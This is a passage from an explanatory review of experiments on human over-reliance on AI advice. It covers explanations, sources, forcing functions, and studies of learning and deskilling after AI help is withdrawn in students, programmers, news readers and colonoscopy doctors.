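Without explanations or sources, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, with no statistically significant difference between the two increases. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

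The best display depends on how accurate the AI is. With an AI that is right half the time, people would get about 53 per cent of answers right with sources alone and 52 per cent with sources and an explanation. If they behaved the same way with an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, they would get 69 per cent right with sources alone and 74 per cent with both. Adding an explanation to the sources would improve people's accuracy once the AI is right more than about 57 per cent of the time.

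Most people, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for people who had sources but didn't open them. People who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, and they spent about twice as long on the question. Even so, they accepted Theta's wrong answer more often than not.

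Sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised their average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. The links in the experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links could make an answer look trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil question, Theta answered yes, but its explanation gave Brazil 213 million of South America's 430 million people, which is just under half. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally and affected only three questions, which people may have found easier for other reasons.

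### Explanations that make checking easier

People could notice the contradiction about Brazil just by comparing two numbers in the same paragraph. To check most of Theta's other explanations, they would have had to look up the facts, which is as much work as answering the question. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that this difference in effort is why explanations so often fail. People weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

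The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so people could check the answer by following it.

Highlighting made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Overall accuracy rose too, so people weren't just rejecting more suggestions. When the AI instead described its route in words ("left, up, right"), people over-relied about as much as they did with no explanation. A larger bonus for right answers also reduced over-reliance, as the theory predicts.

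In another group, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. But the group had only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate of over-reliance could still be as high as 6 or 7 per cent. The design is also hard to use for tasks other than mazes, because software that can mark exactly where an answer goes wrong can usually correct the answer.

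A more realistic aim is to put the evidence in front of people and let them judge it. *VArify* (2026) describes a system for food science questions that shows retrieved evidence before the answer. In a small user study, one participant inspected the evidence first, as the designers had hoped. Another found the sequence confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the button that revealed the answer. A language model also writes the summary of the evidence, so people may not check anything it leaves out. The study reports how people used the display but doesn't show whether they became better at spotting errors.

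Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested what happens when advice takes more effort to use. They recruited 400 people to answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group, the advice on the jars left out the last step, so people had to finish the calculation themselves.

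People with complete advice moved at least slightly towards 91 per cent of the good estimates and 85 per cent of the bad ones. When the last step was missing, they moved towards only 67 and 57 per cent. Their d′ stayed at about 0.3, so they used less advice of both kinds but were no better at telling good advice from bad. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. Many people seem to have decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort, which fits the theory of Vasconcelos and colleagues.

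### Making people wait or answer first

Doctors sometimes use checklists or "diagnostic time-outs" to stop themselves from acting on a first impression. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, meaning interruptions that push people to think analytically when they make a decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation an AI gives, and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is.

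The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time, gave suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these immediately. Others first had to click a button, give their own answer or wait 30 seconds.

| | Advice shown immediately | With a forcing function | No AI |
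|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing functions reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse than those without AI when its advice was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must also have rejected more right advice. The figures imply that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so this small loss cancelled most of the benefit. People probably did become somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, with d′ rising from roughly 0.2 to 0.5.

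People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less on average, though these differences could be due to chance. The evidence that people dislike designs that help them is mainly a correlation, in which those who liked or trusted an interface more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

The researchers worried that forcing functions mainly help people who already enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11 per cent of the time with a forcing function, up from 2 per cent without one. For everyone else, the rise from 3 to 6 per cent was not statistically significant. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient.

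### Forcing thought before and after an AI draft

Language models often produce long drafts, which take more effort to check than a single suggestion. Some models first present a plan of the steps they will take. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans, such as a missing step in a plan for reorganising council minutes.

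Before giving their final verdict, one group of participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step failed or changed, and a third had to do both. The comparison group only clicked "Proceed".

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most. But over-reliance with that question was significantly lower only compared with the "what if" question, not compared with the plain "Proceed" button. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of correct feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with the plain button. This reverses the ranking in the unadjusted results, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either question to the plain button. Participants considered the "what if" question more helpful,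 although those who got it over-relied most often.

People can also do some thinking before the AI writes anything. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) asked 398 people to write at least 200 words about the four-day working week. One group worked without AI, and another could ask a chatbot for text from the start. A third group could use only a tutoring chatbot until their own draft contained a position and a supporting claim. The researchers gave a fourth group the same waiting times as the third, regardless of what people had written.

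| Access to AI-written text | Prompts per person | Share of essay copied from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 3.4 | 47% |
| After stating a position and a claim | 7.7 | 27% |
| After a matched delay | 5.4 | 25% |

People who had to state a position copied much less from the AI, but so did people who had only a delay and the tutoring chatbot. The requirement to state a position therefore doesn't explain the reduction. Less copying also doesn't necessarily mean less over-reliance, because the essays contained no planted errors and copying a good sentence isn't over-reliance.

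To measure judgement more directly, the researchers then asked everyone to find errors in eight AI-written passages without AI help. People who had been required to state a position finished faster than those who had only faced a delay, and found the flawed passages about as accurately. When they found a flawed passage, they were better at saying whether the problem was in the evidence or the reasoning. They had spent longer on their essays than people with immediate access and reported more effort, but their total time was about the same.

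The comparison with the delayed group is weak, though. The researchers recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and 34 of its 94 members never got access to AI-written text before they submitted their essays. A software fault caused 14 of those cases.

### Reminders and highlighted doubts

If an AI marked the uncertain parts of its answers, people could concentrate their checking there. For one group, Bo and colleagues highlighted words in red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37 per cent, and in pink if it was below about 61 per cent. Another group saw a standard reminder at the end of every answer to verify the information. For a third group, the advice on the logic questions gave reasons for an answer without stating the answer.

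The results for the logic questions cover only cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer.

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting made people follow wrong advice less often, but also right advice less often, so d′ rose only a little. This may be partly because the probability a model gives a word is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may give "shows" a low probability only because "suggests" would fit equally well. People who saw highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw plain advice did. Confidence in the highlighting group also rose more after a wrong decision about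 whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

Surprisingly, the reminder had the best result, even though the same sentence appeared under both right and wrong answers. It may have prompted people to reread the argument. But the improvement was barely statistically significant in a study that made many comparisons, and the reminder did not clearly help people tell right answers from wrong ones on the jars. Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between plain advice and any of the other forms.

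*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that adding friction changes how much people rely on advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. This describes the effect of the highlighting fairly well, but it fits the reminder on the logic questions less well. Everyone in the experiment had first answered alone, which is itself a forcing function. Reminders and highlighting may work differently for people who turn to a chatbot before they have thought about the question.

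### Whether the benefits last

Each of these experiments tested people in a single session, and half of Bo and colleagues' participants finished in under ten minutes. The benefits may fade as people get used to a design. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed reminder to lose its effect because people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. If an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, a reminder under every answer is unnecessary 95 times in 100. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions may have worsened automation bias. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, which may also have affected the testers in Anthropic's study.

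Forcing functions are also a bigger burden in daily use than in a short experiment. Someone who asks an AI 40 questions a day would wait an extra 20 minutes if every answer took 30 seconds longer, and would probably switch to a faster tool. People may be more likely to keep using designs that make checking easier, such as the highlighted routes in the mazes, because they save effort, but nobody tested this over weeks of use.

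Liu and colleagues suggest interrupting people only when their behaviour indicates over-reliance, for example when they paste whole paragraphs without editing them. This would reduce interruptions, but the researchers haven't tested it, and some people who paste a paragraph have good reason to trust it. People might also come to take the lack of an interruption as a sign that the answer is right, which would be another form of automation bias.

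## Performance after minutes or hours of AI help

Nearly all the experiments described so far measured how well people did while an AI was available. Other researchers have tested people after taking the AI away.

### The withdrawal design

In a withdrawal design, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then test everyone unaided. Without a comparison group, the results would be easy to misread. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve puzzles in which they put six objects in order from a set of clues. Everyone worked alone at first. Then came 20 minutes in which some people could pay a small part of their score for an AI to reveal an object's position, and finally everyone worked alone again. People who could get this help cheaply ended up placing 1.32 more objects correctly per minute than at the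 start. That looks like evidence that the AI helped them learn, but people who never had it improved by 1.95. (The difference was only weakly significant.)

What a gap in test scores shows also depends on what the comparison group does. If its members practise while the AI does the work for everyone else, the gap shows that people learn less from AI help than from practice, but not that using AI is worse than spending the same time on something unrelated. To show that, researchers would need a third group that didn't practise at all, which none of the three main studies below had.

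The timing of the test also affects the results. People tested immediately after losing the AI may be annoyed about it. A week later they will no longer be annoyed, but they will also have forgotten some of what they learned.

### Fractions and reading questions

Grace Liu and colleagues ran the best-known withdrawal experiments and presented them at a conference in October 2026. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation* (2026) summarizes the popular version of the result.

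In the first two experiments, people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. In the third, they answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test. People in the AI groups had GPT-5 in a sidebar. For the fractions, the researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so people could get the solution by typing "answer?". After 12, 11 or five practice problems, depending on the experiment, the researchers removed the assistant and gave everyone three more problems.

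| Experiment | Group | People analysed | Solved | Skipped | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | AI | 185 | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | No AI | 120 | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| 2: fractions | AI | 308 | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | No AI | 277 | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| 3: reading | AI | 85 | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | No AI | 83 | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could solve them by copying its answers. This removed 26 per cent of the comparison group and only 3 per cent of the AI group, so more of the weakest people stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six, which is still about one extra unsolved problem for every five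 or six people.

The claim about persistence is based on how often people skipped problems, and the evidence for it is more mixed. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The difference was statistically significant in the reading experiment, but it came from about 20 skipped questions in one group and two or three in the other. Answers given in under five seconds also counted as skips.

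Skipping would explain only about half of the performance gap in each experiment, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest comes from people who tried and got the answer wrong.

### Asking for answers or for hints

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant.

| Main use of the AI | People | Solved in the test | Skipped |
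|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who had no AI, and the whole loss seems to be among those who asked for answers. But the researchers randomly assigned only access to the AI, and people chose how to use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) classifies several of the studies in this section the same way.

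People who ignored the assistant (third row) scored 12 points higher than the comparison group, although the assistant can't have taught them fractions. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start. The groups' scores on the first test did not differ significantly, but that test had only three easy problems, so it could have missed real differences. People who asked for hints may also have been better at fractions or more motivated than those who asked for answers.

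### Why people did worse

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up more, though the experiments measured neither. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort. People who never struggle with a problem may also not find out what they can do.

A simpler explanation is that people with AI had practised less. One of the three test problems on fractions was identical to a practice problem, and another reused part of it. People without AI had already worked through that practice problem, and had seen the solution if they got it wrong. Someone who had copied the assistant's answer was in effect solving it for the first time. Liu and colleagues say that, at a minimum, AI help takes the place of practice.

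Frustration at losing the assistant may also have played a part. In the second experiment, the comparison group also had a sidebar, which showed three worked solutions and disappeared before the test. Both groups therefore saw a similar change on screen, but losing a few examples that people have already seen is much less frustrating than losing an assistant that does all the work.

In the second experiment, the researchers also gave the groups different instructions. They encouraged the comparison group to use pen and paper and take their time, and told the AI group to feel free to ask for hints, answers or solutions. Some people without AI may therefore have started the test with paper in front of them and already working more slowly. Nobody earned more for right answers, so people who felt like giving up had little reason to continue.

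### A plain chatbot and a guarded tutor

A trial at a Turkish high school is less open to these objections, because the students had good reason to try hard in the test and knew the routine. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

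Each class had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. A teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The comparison group had only their books and notes. A second group also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. A third group had a tutor based on the same model, which was given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to offer hints without revealing the answer. The table combines the comparison group's averages with the estimated effects in the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

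| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The often-quoted 17 per cent drop is a fall of 5.4 points out of 100. Given the margin of error, the true fall could be between about one and ten points. The tutor more than doubled students' practice scores but made no detectable difference to their exam scores, so practice scores were a poor measure of how much they had learned.

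Students who used the plain chatbot did not think they had done worse or learned less, and those who used the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

The plain chatbot may have harmed learning by teaching students wrong methods. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. But its errors of logic on a practice problem made little difference to how much students' scores fell on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch", often just asking it for the answer. If so, a more accurate chatbot would not prevent the harm, and might make copying more attractive. The plain chatbot's mistakes may still have contributed, though, because the estimated fall for problems it always got right was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

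Unlike the chatbot, the tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, so the trial can't show which difference prevented the harm. Students with the tutor also practised on laptops and then lost them for the exam, yet they did about as well as students who had used only books, so losing a helpful tool was not enough by itself to lower scores.

### Programmers learning a new library

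In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested adults learning something for their work. The 52 participants were programmers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

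The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time the assistant saved them.

The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors while working, compared with one for those with AI. The group without AI also ran into more errors that came from misunderstanding Trio, and fixing these taught them ideas that the quiz tested. The gap in finding faults is worrying if programmers are to check AI-written code. Hamsa Bastani, quoted in Knowledge at Wharton, makes a similar point about students, saying they may never build the skills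 they need to use AI well if they rely on it too early.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with AI into six patterns of use.

| Pattern of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
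| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, about the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33 per cent. Again, people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more curious. The best result comes from only two people. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so extra time and effort don't seem to help unless people use them to understand the code.

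In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. About 25 per cent still did in the second, after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check. The same problem could affect any online experiment of this kind. Liu and colleagues asked people online not to use AI, so some of their comparison group may have used it too. If they used it during practice, the real effect of AI help could be larger than the measured one.

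### Learning less or losing a skill

None of these three studies shows that people lost an ability they already had. The programmers knew nothing about Trio beforehand, so a low score can only mean they learned less. The Turkish students were reviewing topics they had met before, but they took no test at the start of each session, so there was no baseline for measuring a decline.

The second fractions experiment comes closest, because everyone took a short test first. People who mainly asked for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final test than on the first. But the first test had only one-step problems, while two of the three final problems had more steps. The comparison group did about equally well on both tests, probably because practice made up for the harder problems. The people who mainly asked for answers may have stayed at their starting level.

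Every group got better at the logic puzzles. People with cheap AI help were as accurate in the final round as everyone else, but they took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had no AI. They had missed some of the practice that made the others faster.

Failing to learn a skill may be harder to spot than losing one. *AI as Teammate* points out that deskilling shows up when someone does worse on an assessment they used to pass. A programmer who never learned Trio has no earlier score to compare against, so an employer may notice the gap only when the AI's code fails and nobody can fix it.

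### Studies that found no harm, or a gain

Other withdrawal studies found that AI help did not lower unaided performance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes one by Fan and colleagues in which 117 people wrote essays. Those with ChatGPT wrote better essays, but there was no detectable difference in how much they learned. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played a board game with AI help did better while they had it but showed no reliable advantage afterwards. Those who did best with the AI tended to do worse without it, perhaps because the weakest players relied on it most.

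In a randomised trial, law students who had used AI to pull together legal materials later wrote a better legal analysis without it, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, in which the law professor Daniel Schwarcz discusses the trial, notes that the result surprised the researchers. The students may have reasoned better, or they may just have had better groundwork.

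The most detailed evidence of a gain comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In this study, 211 students at Middlebury College in the US had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students could use AI in a randomly chosen half of the laboratory sessions, and only ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia in the rest. Everyone then took a test without AI or other sources.

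Students who could use AI scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. Some of this gain may come from cheating, because students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules during the test. Excluding everyone who admitted this roughly halves the effect.

A surprise second test about a week later is better evidence, because nobody broke the rules. The AI group still scored 3.9 points above an average of 50.0 per cent, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group also wrote somewhat better essays unaided. Because of the delay, frustration or a passing mood is unlikely to have affected the comparison.

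These results are compatible with the other studies because the AI took over a different part of the work. In the fractions and programming experiments, AI could do the same work that the later test required. At Middlebury, the tests were about the essay topic, and AI could both explain the topic and write the essay. Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Those who mainly had AI write for them handed in better essays in the first session, but had lost that advantage a week later.

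Among the Middlebury students who used AI, 61 per cent worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain things, and only 9 per cent mainly had it do the work. In Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment, 61 per cent mainly asked for answers. The Middlebury students knew that a test would follow, and each right answer earned them a ticket in a $100 lottery, whereas Liu and colleagues paid people the same however well they did. People may be more likely to use AI to learn when they have something to gain from learning.

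## Skills after weeks or months of AI help

The second test at Middlebury came about a week after students had used AI. Losing a skill through disuse probably takes much longer.

### Surveys of people who use AI heavily

Surveys are the quickest way to look for long-term effects, because people can report years of AI use in a single questionnaire. An often-quoted 2025 survey by Michael Gerlich linked heavier use of AI tools with weaker critical thinking. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a self-reflection tool for people who use AI, cites another study in which university students who used ChatGPT heavily reported growing difficulty retaining knowledge.

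Heavy AI users may do worse on tests of critical thinking because people who already struggle with such tasks turn to AI more. Suppose 100 people take a test, and half score 70 while the other half score 50. If ten of the stronger group and 40 of the weaker group use AI heavily, the heavy users will average 54 and everyone else 66, even though AI has changed nobody's score. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. Testing the same people repeatedly avoids this problem, but researchers then have to show that nothing else caused any change in their scores.

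### A month of judging news with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed people who used AI to judge whether news was real. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab, recruited 105 adults online, and 67 of them finished the study and passed its attention checks. Everyone used the AI, so there was no comparison group.

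The study had three sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each one, participants first judged four news items alone, each a headline with a picture. Half the items were fabricated. Participants then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, for up to nine exchanges per item, and judged them again. The chatbot could search the web and tried to persuade anyone who was wrong. Finally, participants judged new items without the chatbot.

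The chatbot raised accuracy by 22.4 percentage points in week 0, 15.3 in week 2 and 26.1 in week 4. The table combines these gains with the changes in people's starting accuracy. Its figures are percentage points above or below their scores at the start of week 0.

| Session | Alone, before the chat | Same items, after the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | 0 | +22.4 |
| Week 2 | +3.4 | +18.7 |
| Week 4 | −6.8 | +19.3 |

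The gain was largest in week 4 mainly because people started from a lower level. Their accuracy with the chatbot was slightly lower than in week 0.

In the last part of each session, people judged new items just after using the chatbot. Their accuracy on these items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, which is the loss that made the news. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study started, but even the week 0 test came after people had used the chatbot.

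Accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting loss, because people had gone two weeks without the study's chatbot. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about two, so the difference could be due to chance or reflect a real decline. Rani and colleagues think people partly recovered between sessions, and that dependence or tiredness straight after using the AI explains at least some of the larger fall.

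Without a comparison group, it isn't clear that AI caused even the larger fall. People may have put less effort into their third 40-minute session, especially as they earned $8 regardless of how well they did. The later items may also have been harder, because the researchers split a pool of only 49 across the three sessions.

Nearly all of the fall in accuracy came from fabricated items, where it dropped by about 26 points. If people had only become more willing to call everything real, they should have got more of the real items right, but they didn't. So unless the last set of fakes was harder to spot, people became worse over the month at telling real news from fake in the minutes after using the chatbot.

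### Passive users and people who felt they were improving

Rani and colleagues also compared what participants wrote about the AI in weeks 0 and 4. They classified 14 people, or 21 per cent, as "Dependency Developers", who drifted from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. One wrote in week 4 that they had been "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories. But the researchers also quote this participant as an example of another group, people who grew more sceptical of the AI, so their categories are hard to tell apart.

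Another 18 people, or 27 per cent, were sceptical at first but later said the AI had taught them to spot false news. MIT News is presumably describing them when it reports that roughly a quarter felt they were improving as their performance declined. But the decline is an average across all 67 participants, so these 18 may have done better or worse than the average.

### Chatbots that ask questions

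Danry told MIT News that AIs that "tell" people the answer are more likely to make them reliant, while those that "ask" are better at helping them learn to judge for themselves. The evidence comes from using software to classify the chatbot's tactics in each conversation. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, such as which details a person could verify, people tended to be slightly less accurate during the chat but more accurate on new fake items afterwards (a correlation of 0.29).

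This is only weak support for designing chatbots that ask questions. The researchers tested many tactics, and this correlation barely reached statistical significance. They also didn't randomly assign people to a chatbot that asked or one that told. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with people's accuracy before the chat. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had learned from the questions over the weeks, but the chatbot also adapted its replies to what people wrote, so those who were already good at spotting fakes may have prompted more questions. Some questions may even do harm, as people tended to do worse after the chatbot asked how confident they were (−0.42).

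Being worse without a chatbot matters mainly because chatbots are sometimes wrong or unavailable. The chatbot in this study was right about every item only because the researchers had first removed the six, out of 55, that it got wrong. In ordinary use, it would have been wrong about roughly one such item in nine, and people would have needed their own judgement to notice. Participants who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81 per cent of conversations. Because the chatbot was always right, the study can't show how often participants would have given up a right answer for a wrong one.

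### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

Skilled professionals have more to lose than people judging news online. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged about 28 years' experience.

In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. It was on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change.

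| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Allowing for chance, the true fall in unaided detection could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, something other than AI that changed at the same time could have caused some or all of the fall.

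Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Zhou (2025), reviewing the study for the American College of Gastroenterology in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study gives no figures for withdrawal time, the time doctors spend inspecting the bowel as they draw the instrument out, which can strongly affect detection.

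Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, such as patients' age and sex. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent of younger ones. For age alone to lower detection by six points, the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59, so age can't explain much of the drop. The share of men rose, which should have increased detection, since men have more adenomas. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

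The researchers couldn't adjust for unrecorded factors. For instance, the reason for the examination was unknown for 35 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and 40 per cent after.

The results with the AI switched on make the fall harder to interpret. In randomised trials, AI increases the share of examinations in which doctors find an adenoma by about eight percentage points. If nothing else had changed, the Polish doctors should have had a higher detection rate with AI than they used to have alone, but their rate was slightly lower (25.3 against 28.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance). They may have become less vigilant even with the AI on, or a change in patients or workload may have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on, with the AI making up for part of the drop.

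The fall was also very uneven. Detection fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 points among the 14 men, though the men's fall could be chance. The clinic with the highest rate beforehand, 39.7 per cent, had the largest fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

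### Follow-ups in Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial tested how well doctors perform after they stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

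| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps more often than before and three less often.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. Given the margin of error, the experienced doctors' true rate after AI could be as low as about 23 per cent, which would be a fall almost as large as in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their last phase came on average about two years after they joined the trial, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss caused by AI.

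Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If deskilling is temporary, the Polish doctors may have lost vigilance, which can return once people know they are working without AI, but kept their ability to recognise an adenoma.

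A Japanese study fits this explanation less well, because its doctors also did some examinations with AI and some without during the same period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 examinations at a hospital that had installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Detection without AI didn't decline over three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of patients before AI arrived kept improving, and the others showed no significant change.

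Doctors could also improve for other reasons over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the result, notes that the study covered only one centre and that the team included developers of the AI system.

*Augmentation or erosion?* searched the medical literature and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That study measured doctors' performance for three months after AI was introduced and never tested them after a break from it, so it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill.

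### Whether doctors need the skill if the AI stays

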